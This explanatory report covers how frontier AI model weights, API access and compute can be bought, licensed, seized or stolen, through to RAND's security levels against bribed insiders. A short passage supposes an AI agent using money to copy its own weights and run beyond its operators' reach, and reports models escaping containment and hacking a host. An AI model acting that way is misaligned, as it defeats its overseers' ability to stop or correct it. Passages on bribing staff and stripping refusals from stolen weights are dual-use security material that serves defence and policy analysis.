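# Buying control of frontier AI models: weights, API access and compute

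## What it means to buy control of an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. The company that trains the model, its developer, usually keeps the model to itself and charges others to use it. Someone who wants more than that, or wants different terms, can pay for a copy of the model, access to the developer's copy, the computers that models run on, or the developer itself. Each purchase gives the buyer a different kind of power over what the model does. The purchases also differ in who can monitor the buyer and who can take the power back, so developers and governments guard them differently, with measures ranging from identity checks on customers to export licences for chips.

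### Weights, access and compute

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the model gives useful answers. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a technical paper on protecting models while they run. Stored as a file, the weights take up terabytes, which a few ordinary disk drives can hold.

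Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who has the weights avoids that cost. RAND names only two other things they need, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

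Some developers let anyone download a model's weights for free. Such a model is called open-weight, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. If the developer keeps the weights, the model is called closed.

Most customers buy API access, not weights. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's machines and get answers back. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on this way of releasing models, describes the control it gives the developer, who can vet any change a customer wants to make to the model and cap the number of requests so that nobody collects enough answers to train a copy on them (a practice now known as distillation).

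Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A buyer can own or rent them. The largest clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 leading chips of that time drew more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Running a trained model for one customer takes far less power.

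### How a model answers a request

Suppose a law firm has an API account and wants a summary of a contract. Its program sends the text to the host, the company whose machines run the model, along with a key that identifies the account. The host's software checks the account and may screen the text for prohibited uses. It then splits the text into tokens and passes them to chips that hold the weights in memory. The chips multiply the numbers that represent the text by the weights, layer after layer, to produce the next token of the answer. They repeat this until the answer is complete. The host sends the answer back, bills the firm and may keep a record of the exchange.

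So the firm holds its question, its key and the answer. The host holds these too, along with the weights, but not the firm's own copy of the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the request, the weights and the answer must all be unencrypted in the same machine, because the arithmetic needs the actual values and methods of computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for models of this size. Cohere's *Security Model*, a Canadian developer's guide for its customers, acknowledges that in an ordinary set-up the company that supplies the machines can therefore read anything in their memory.

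A company other than the developer can host a model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. The developer delivers the model, and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' requests, according to AWS's *Data protection*. However, for two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

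A customer can run a model in its own building without being able to read the weights. Certain chips make this possible because they have a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer ships the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a machine that proves it is running the approved program. NVIDIA's guide to such systems, *Trust & Threat Model*, notes that the operator can still switch the machine off.

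### Five powers

"Control" is too coarse a word for all this. It covers at least five powers, and a buyer can have some without the others.

Running a model means making it produce answers. Directing it means choosing its tasks, including tasks its developer would refuse. Modifying it means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Excluding others means deciding who else may use the model. The last power is to use the model so that no outsider sees the requests or can stop the use. The host can usually both monitor use and stop it, though the sealed chips show that engineers can separate these abilities.

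| Power | Readable copy of the weights | API account | Rented compute | Ownership of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Yes, given compute | Yes, while the host allows it | Only a model whose weights the buyer already has | Yes |
| Direct it | Yes | Within the host's rules and the model's refusals | Yes, within the landlord's terms | Yes, within the law |
| Modify it | Yes | Only through fine-tuning, if the host sells it | Yes, for weights the buyer has | Yes |
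| Exclude others | No; the developer still has its copy | No | Only from those machines | Yes, unless the weights are already public |
| Use it unobserved and beyond recall | Yes, on the buyer's own machines | No | In part; the landlord can end the lease and can usually look | Largely, though staff can see and the state can step in |

Rented compute looks weak in the table because it comes without a model and only increases what the buyer can do with one they already have. Exclusion is the hardest power to buy. The developer still has the model after a buyer gets a copy of the weights, so a buyer who wants to be the only one with a capability has to gain control of the developer, or at least get an exclusive deal with it.

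A contract can give the buyer some of these powers and withhold others. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records, as undisputed, that once a model is installed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Anthropic's terms forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon could therefore run the model without Anthropic being able to watch or stop it, but lacked permission to direct it freely.

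### Why a sale of weights is practically irreversible

A host can monitor use, limit a customer's usage rate, investigate, update the safeguards, revoke access or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes graded limits on access to models, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety training and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

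Customers who don't hold a model's weights can lose access to it when the developer switches it off, as happened in the summer of 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for all customers that same day to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said this affected hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 eighteen days later, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). If those customers had held the weights, Anthropic could not have switched the models off for them.

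A contract can oblige a buyer of weights to delete them, and a court can order it, but neither can establish that no other copy exists. Websites that host open-weight models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers but a poor one to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Sellers can take some comfort that a sold copy does not update. Claude models, for example, do not update like ordinary software, and an improved version requires training a new model to replace the old one. A buyer of last year's weights can keep that model indefinitely but does not get the newer ones.

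### Purchase, theft, download and seizure

In a purchase, someone with the right to sell a model chooses to hand over the model, or the use of it, for payment. Weights can also change hands without a sale. A thief takes them without consent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no seller's agreement because the developer has already made it available to everyone, so the download gives them no advantage over anyone else. Seizure by a state differs from a purchase, even if the state pays, because the developer cannot refuse.

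The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to that last case. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead obtain the service without the two restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He chose the supply chain designation, and in August the US District Court held it unlawful. In the June order, by contrast, the government exercised the power to exclude others from a model without buying or taking anything.

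Leading companies' AI models can still be stolen. *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a December 2026 article on the Greek news site Newsit, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about the third of RAND's five security levels, or slightly below it. That is enough to protect against ordinary attackers, but not against the most capable states.

Bribing a developer's employee to hand over a model's weights is economically a purchase, but legally it is theft because the weights belong to the developer. RAND lists bribery among 38 ways of stealing weights, and American law takes the same view of the person who pays. Under U.S. Code § 1831, *Economic espionage*, which covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign government, anyone who knowingly "receives, buys, or possesses" a stolen trade secret commits a crime. Section 1832, *Theft of trade secrets*, uses the same verbs for commercial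 cases. As with other purchases, money helps, since a richer buyer can offer larger bribes to more employees. Any scheme that checks only the developer's customers will miss this buyer, who never becomes a customer.

### Who would want to buy

A rival developer mostly wants to modify and build. It can distill another company's model, using it as a teacher for its own, or it can buy chips. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reported that American officials then accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and that one of them thought it had almost certainly trained Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. The same issue quoted the head of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, telling investors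 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

Foreign states care most about the fifth power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that the June cut-off showed allied governments they could lose a frontier model overnight. A state that uses a model for espionage must also worry about being watched. RUSI cites a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group could run and direct the model, but its activity was observed.

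Criminal groups have smaller budgets but need much the same thing, a model that runs, does not refuse requests, and sends no record of its use to anyone. They have little need to keep others from using it. The developer's own government can already exclude others by law. Judging by the Pentagon's demands, it wants to buy the freedom to decide how the model is used.

Keeping others from using a model matters most to a wealthy faction, meaning a small group that seeks political power, because the model gives it no advantage if everyone else can use it too. *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists exclusive access by a few people among its risk factors for a seizure of power.

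The most unusual potential buyer is an AI agent with money, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself and can pay for things. If such an agent tried to keep running against its operators' wishes, it would need a copy of its own weights and a place to run them that its operators couldn't shut down. Transformer also reported that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, but an agent with money could rent machines instead.

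### One forbidden task, three purchases

A faction might want to sort the private messages of a few million citizens by political loyalty. If it asks Anthropic openly, it can expect a refusal, because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon do anything similar to Americans.

A faction with an API account gets the best model immediately. But the model's training makes it likely to refuse, automatic safeguards can detect the activity and sometimes interrupt it, and the terms of use give the host grounds to close the account. Even honest customers meet refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners resolved the matter with the agency. The faction could hardly do the same without revealing its purpose. It might still get part of the work done, since Anthropic concedes that no developer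 can currently make a model resist every trick, and relies on monitoring to catch what gets through. But the host can see the traffic, which would be conspicuous at millions of messages, and the host or a government can stop it within the day.

A faction that buys a readable copy of the weights is no longer subject to the developer's controls. It can train the refusals away and run the model in its own building, where only its own staff and technicians see what the model does. Anyone who wants to stop the faction has to find the building and have the force or legal authority to enter it. The difficulty for the faction is finding a seller.

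Renting compute lets the faction avoid the model's seller, because it can load an open-weight model and remove its refusals in the same way. The compute provider knows who is paying and how many chips are in use, can usually read the memory if it chooses to, and can end the lease. The faction would then move its model to another provider. It does give up some quality, though in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Sorting messages by loyalty does not require a frontier model, so for this task rented compute is probably the purchase to worry about, and guarding frontier weights would do little to prevent it. For a task that only the newest models can manage, the faction must again choose between a monitored account and weights that nobody will lawfully sell it.

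## Lawful purchase of weights: licences, private installations and company takeovers

Some buyers, nearly all of them large companies or governments, can lawfully obtain a closed model's weights. Some take a licence, which is permission to use the model on agreed terms. Others pay for a private installation, which is a copy of the model on machines that the customer owns or controls. A buyer can also try to acquire the developer itself, the only purchase that would bring all five powers. No outsider has yet taken over a leading developer against its will.

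### Licences

In March 2024 Microsoft paid a reported $650 million to Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Most of the money was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft also hired the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of his staff. That August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the language models of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Google also rehired the two founders, who had left Google to start the company.

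Both buyers already had access to stronger models, so they probably wanted the people more than the weights. A licence fee let them pay the start-ups' investors without a formal takeover, which competition authorities might have held up. Britain's competition authority still examined the Inflection deal. It decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together count as a merger, but it cleared the deal.

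Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models matters more, because those models are at the frontier. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in April. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

The April announcement does not mention weights, but the previous version of the deal, from October 2025, did. According to a summary by Lockwood, an engineer who publishes notes on AI infrastructure, Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until a panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, if that came sooner. This limit did not apply to Microsoft's rights to the weights, the model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. If,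 as seems likely, this part of the deal still stands, Microsoft can run and modify OpenAI's models on its own machines for about six more years.

Microsoft has lost most of its power to exclude others. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, the new terms ended its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. That right only kept out rival cloud companies, since OpenAI always served its own customers. Neither company has announced what happens to Microsoft's copies of the models when the licence expires.

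Apple's deal with Google shows that the legal label on a contract is a poor guide to the control it gives. In January 2026 the two companies announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. According to press reports collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Apple pays about $1 billion a year under a cloud computing contract, not a licence. The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model*, citing a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, reports that Apple nevertheless has complete access to a Gemini model inside its own data centres. It adds that Apple may fine-tune the model and use it to produce smaller ones.

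Apple has done so. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple executives described five new models in June 2026. Apple trained four of them on its own data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. A licence that permits distillation is hard to take back in full. If Google ended the contract, Apple would presumably have to stop running Gemini, but it would still have those four models unless the contract obliges it to delete them.

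The fifth and most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple had the chips set up so that they could not expose the contents of its servers, and it told users that it "retains complete control" over the software, according to Mint's *Apple now asks users before sending Apple Intelligence requests to Google Cloud* (2026). Google still owns the machines and could switch them off, so Apple has privacy but not full protection against recall.

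### Private installations

OpenAI has delivered frontier model weights to a customer's site, the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. This account comes from Keating's (2026) Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij excerpts on the forum LessWrong.

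Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that by August 2025 OpenAI's o3 was running on a classified network for scientists from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos has the machine and decides who logs in, so it can stop using the model at any time. OpenAI presumably cannot see the requests or switch the model off from outside. In its announcement, Los Alamos does not say whether its staff may retrain the model or copy its weights.

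The Pentagon's installation of Claude Gov is better documented, because Anthropic and the government described it in court. Anthropic's role ends once it supplies the model to the department or a main contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything.

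Ordinary companies can buy something similar. Since 2025 Google has sold Gemini on machines in the customer's own building, including machines with no internet connection. Cohere built much of its business on private installations. A developer worried about copying can use the sealed chips described earlier.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can alter them | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
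| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Microsoft, alongside OpenAI | Microsoft, if the October 2025 terms still apply | Microsoft at any time; the licence runs out in 2032 |
| Apple's use of Gemini | Apple, alongside Google | Apple, by fine-tuning | Apple; Google by ending the contract |
| o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory, alongside OpenAI | Not public | The laboratory |
| Claude Gov | The Pentagon's contractors and cloud providers, alongside Anthropic | Not Anthropic, which can only supply a replacement | The Pentagon |
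| Installation on sealed chips | The customer, in encrypted form | The developer, by sending a new version | The customer; also the developer, if it controls the key |

All these customers can run a model, and most can do so without the developer observing them. None can exclude others from using it. They differ most in their power to modify the model, which affects how freely they can direct it, because a customer who may not retrain a model has to accept whatever refusals the developer trained into it.

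An installation without sealed chips also creates a new security risk for the developer, because the customer's technicians can probably copy the weights even if the contract forbids it. Weak security at either organisation could then expose the weights.

### Buying the developer

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the non-profit that governed OpenAI. Four days later the board unanimously rejected the bid, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. The purchase would have given Musk's group every OpenAI model, released or not, and the power to cut off other users. But Microsoft would have kept its licence, so the group could not have excluded everyone.

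The board could refuse because a non-profit has no shareholders. If the directors of an ordinary company reject a bid, the bidder can offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders. The directors of a non-profit must serve its charitable purpose, and a high price alone does not oblige them to sell.

OpenAI reorganised that October, but the non-profit stayed in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Microsoft owns 27% but doesn't have that right. A buyer could therefore acquire every share outside the Foundation, about three-quarters of the company, without gaining the power to appoint directors.

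Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares. Court filings from early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. The trust is not a complete barrier, though, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent.

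Other developers rely on founders with extra votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so nobody can buy control of Gemini's developer without their agreement. This arrangement prevents a takeover only if the founder opposes it. When SpaceX bought the developer xAI in February 2026, Musk controlled both companies, and no independent owner could block the deal.

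All these defences protect the company's shares and board seats, but they do less to stop a buyer from hiring its staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft offered him and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had a licence to the models, the computers to run them and the money to pay the staff, which was nearly enough to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. By the summer of 2024, the same combination of licence and hiring had worked on a smaller scale at Inflection and Character.AI.

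A stock-market listing makes a developer's shares easier to buy but does not necessarily put control up for sale. Anyone can buy listed shares, and a bidder can make an offer directly to public shareholders. But the company's charter still fixes how many votes each share carries, so a foundation, trust or founder with special rights keeps those rights unless the charter changes. Listing also makes it harder to build a large stake secretly. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it within days.

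The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their shareholders gain little power over the models already released, because both companies have published the weights. A controlling shareholder could still stop the companies from publishing the weights of future models.

Governments can block foreign buyers even when the sellers agree. In the United States, an interagency committee known as CFIUS reviews foreign takeovers, and the president can forbid a deal or order the buyer to undo it. For companies with sensitive technology, the committee can also review a minority stake if it gives the investor a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. Passive stakes are usually exempt, which helps explain how MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, could invest in both OpenAI and xAI. Britain requires buyers to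 notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work.

These reviews would not stop the wealthy faction described in the previous section if its members and money were American. Competition authorities could examine its bid, but they look for harm to competition, and a buyer who owned no other AI company would probably cause none. The main protection against a domestic buyer is the developer's corporate structure, which a few directors, trustees or founders could give up.

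### The Pentagon as a paying customer

The Pentagon had its private installation and an agreement worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic still forbade the two uses. The Pentagon's attempt to get permission for them is the clearest test so far of whether a customer can set the terms.

Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. The ultimatum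 and the supply chain designation followed within two months.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake might kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it appears to. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

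The department's main argument was about authority. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a military that depends on a supplier faces uncertainty in planning operations if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could phone for permission when it needed an exception.

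Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a model after delivery, and the evidence against that claim was strong. The more serious part of the department's case seems to be that Claude might refuse an order because Anthropic trained it to before delivery, and a commander could discover this at a bad moment. Testing reduces that risk but cannot cover every situation.

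Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. In August the District Court in California struck down the designation made under Section 3252, a procurement law. It found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". It also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

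On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that a supplier will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that manipulation does not have to be malicious. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

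Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also doubts the majority's reading in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), because almost any supplier could qualify as a risk under it, including a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

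Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic cannot work on defence contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Both may still use Claude in other work and sell it to other customers, including other federal agencies.

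The department has therefore not been able to buy Anthropic's permission, but it has made refusal expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department could also buy from other developers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A customer this large has to accept a developer's restrictions only while every other developer with a comparable model insists on them too.

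### What export law still covers

The Pentagon is an American customer, but export law would apply if an American developer sold its weights abroad. The rules would be less specific than those that existed on paper for most of 2025 and 2026.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control for model weights, classification 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country unless an exception applied, such as the one for companies based in allied countries. BIS would normally have refused licences for most destinations and granted them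 for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to American export rules.

The rule did not cover open-weight models. A developer might have needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but could have published them worldwide without one. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. Each larger open release would therefore have raised the threshold for control.

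BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not remove the text until a regulation released on 16 November 2026, which mainly restricts the remote use of advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the removal takes effect when the regulation is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and BIS had scheduled publication for 19 November.

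Without 4E091, closed weights most likely fall into the residual class of goods and technology that companies can send to most countries without a licence. A seller still needs a licence for embargoed countries and for certain military uses. It also needs one for companies on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) notes. A listed company could try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

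BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. The letter reportedly relied on existing powers over exports for military intelligence, and BIS never published it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If BIS can use those powers to restrict access to a model, it can presumably use them to restrict a sale of its weights. Such letters are less predictable for a developer than 4E091, because they may arrive after it has signed a contract, whereas it could have checked 4E091's published threshold beforehand.

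The removal probably also weakens investment review. A foreign investor must notify CFIUS in advance of certain deals if the American company would need an export licence to send its technology to that investor. The classification for weights could have triggered that duty when the company owned a large enough closed model. CFIUS can still review a deal without being notified, but it has to find out about the deal itself.

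Suppose an American developer sold a readable copy of its best model to three customers. Selling to a German manufacturer most likely requires no licence now, unless BIS sends a letter requiring one. Even under 4E091, the developer probably would not have had to apply for one, because of the exception for companies in allied countries. Selling to a Chinese company on the Entity List requires a licence with or without 4E091. Selling to an American company with American owners and staff has never required one, because the weights would not leave the country or reach a foreign national.

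## Weights sold by insiders and the security levels meant to prevent it

A buyer whom no developer will serve can offer money to someone with access to the weights, such as an employee, a supplier or a person who already holds a stolen copy. Customer checks don't catch such a buyer, so the main obstacles are criminal law and the developer's own security.

### Who can be paid

An employee may cooperate for money, out of resentment or for a cause. RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who is asking and why. Someone who would never knowingly help a foreign state might help a person they believe is campaigning for openness, or accept a fee for what looks like an ordinary product trial. Loyalty to the developer is therefore weaker protection than it seems. A recruiter can also threaten employees or their families, and a bribe can turn into extortion once the employee has done a small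 favour they need to hide. A patient state can instead train candidates and have them apply for jobs at the developer.

Suppliers' staff may also have access to the weights, and a rich buyer can acquire the whole supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

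Some copies of model weights are held outside the developer. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model spread online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak of one of its models and blamed an employee of an early customer. Nobody is known to have paid for either leak, but the Mistral case illustrates the risk of private installations. Anyone who holds a stolen copy can sell it many times, presumably at a falling price.

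Buyers can also use money to influence the developer's leadership. An investor might press the company into a partnership that gives outsiders access, or executives might secretly sell access themselves. Controls on ordinary staff do little to prevent this, because the people in charge of the controls have approved the deal.

### RAND's estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. The study sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, and human intelligence, which means recruiting or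 pressuring people. RAND listed a method if it found real-world examples, if most of the experts who commented expected the method to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they commit to a single operation. The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and RAND combined their estimates into rough scores. These are the scores for three of the methods that money can buy.

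| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Bribery or extortion | Planted employee | Supplier with access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 60–80% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
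| 4. Leading state agencies, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 60–80% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| 5. Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | 60–80% |

These numbers do not mean that a million dollars buys a 60–80% chance of getting a frontier model. RAND assumed a target with the basic security of an average technology company, and it counted a bribe as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if most of the theft remained. The third class also includes insiders who act on their own account without a bribe, and RAND scored each class by its most capable member. The experts' views on human intelligence varied widely, and most of them commented on only a minority of the 38 methods.

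However, each score covers only one operation against one target, and a buyer can approach several employees. If each approach had an independent 20% chance of success, a buyer who made five would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real approaches are not independent, because one employee who reports an offer alerts the whole company.

### What each level adds against a bribed insider

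RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level that should probably stop it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also has everything in levels 1 and 2.

At level 1, the developer gives access to the weights only to the groups that need it and logs who opened them. It otherwise trusts employees to keep sensitive files inside the company, so little would stop a bribed employee from leaking the weights.

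At RAND's security level 2, a company stores the weights only on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to work with the weights, nobody can edit the logs, and the company searches its network for stray copies. These measures make it easier to identify a thief afterwards. But RAND did not design level 2 to stop insiders, and it calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

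Level 3 is the first that should stop a bribed employee. The main idea is to let people work with a model without being able to copy its weights. In one version, researchers run any code they like on a protected machine, but the machine releases only a small amount of data. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher and, as an example, a limit of 50 accounts.

If the model takes up one terabyte, a bribed researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 83 years to steal it. RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in only four bits and still have a good model. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the theft would then take one researcher about 21 years, or all 50 researchers working together five months. The quota is therefore a strong defence against one insider but a poor one against a large group. RAND's examples are also inconsistent for a model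 of this size, because it suggests keeping the total output below about 1% of the weights' size per year, which is less than a single researcher's yearly quota.

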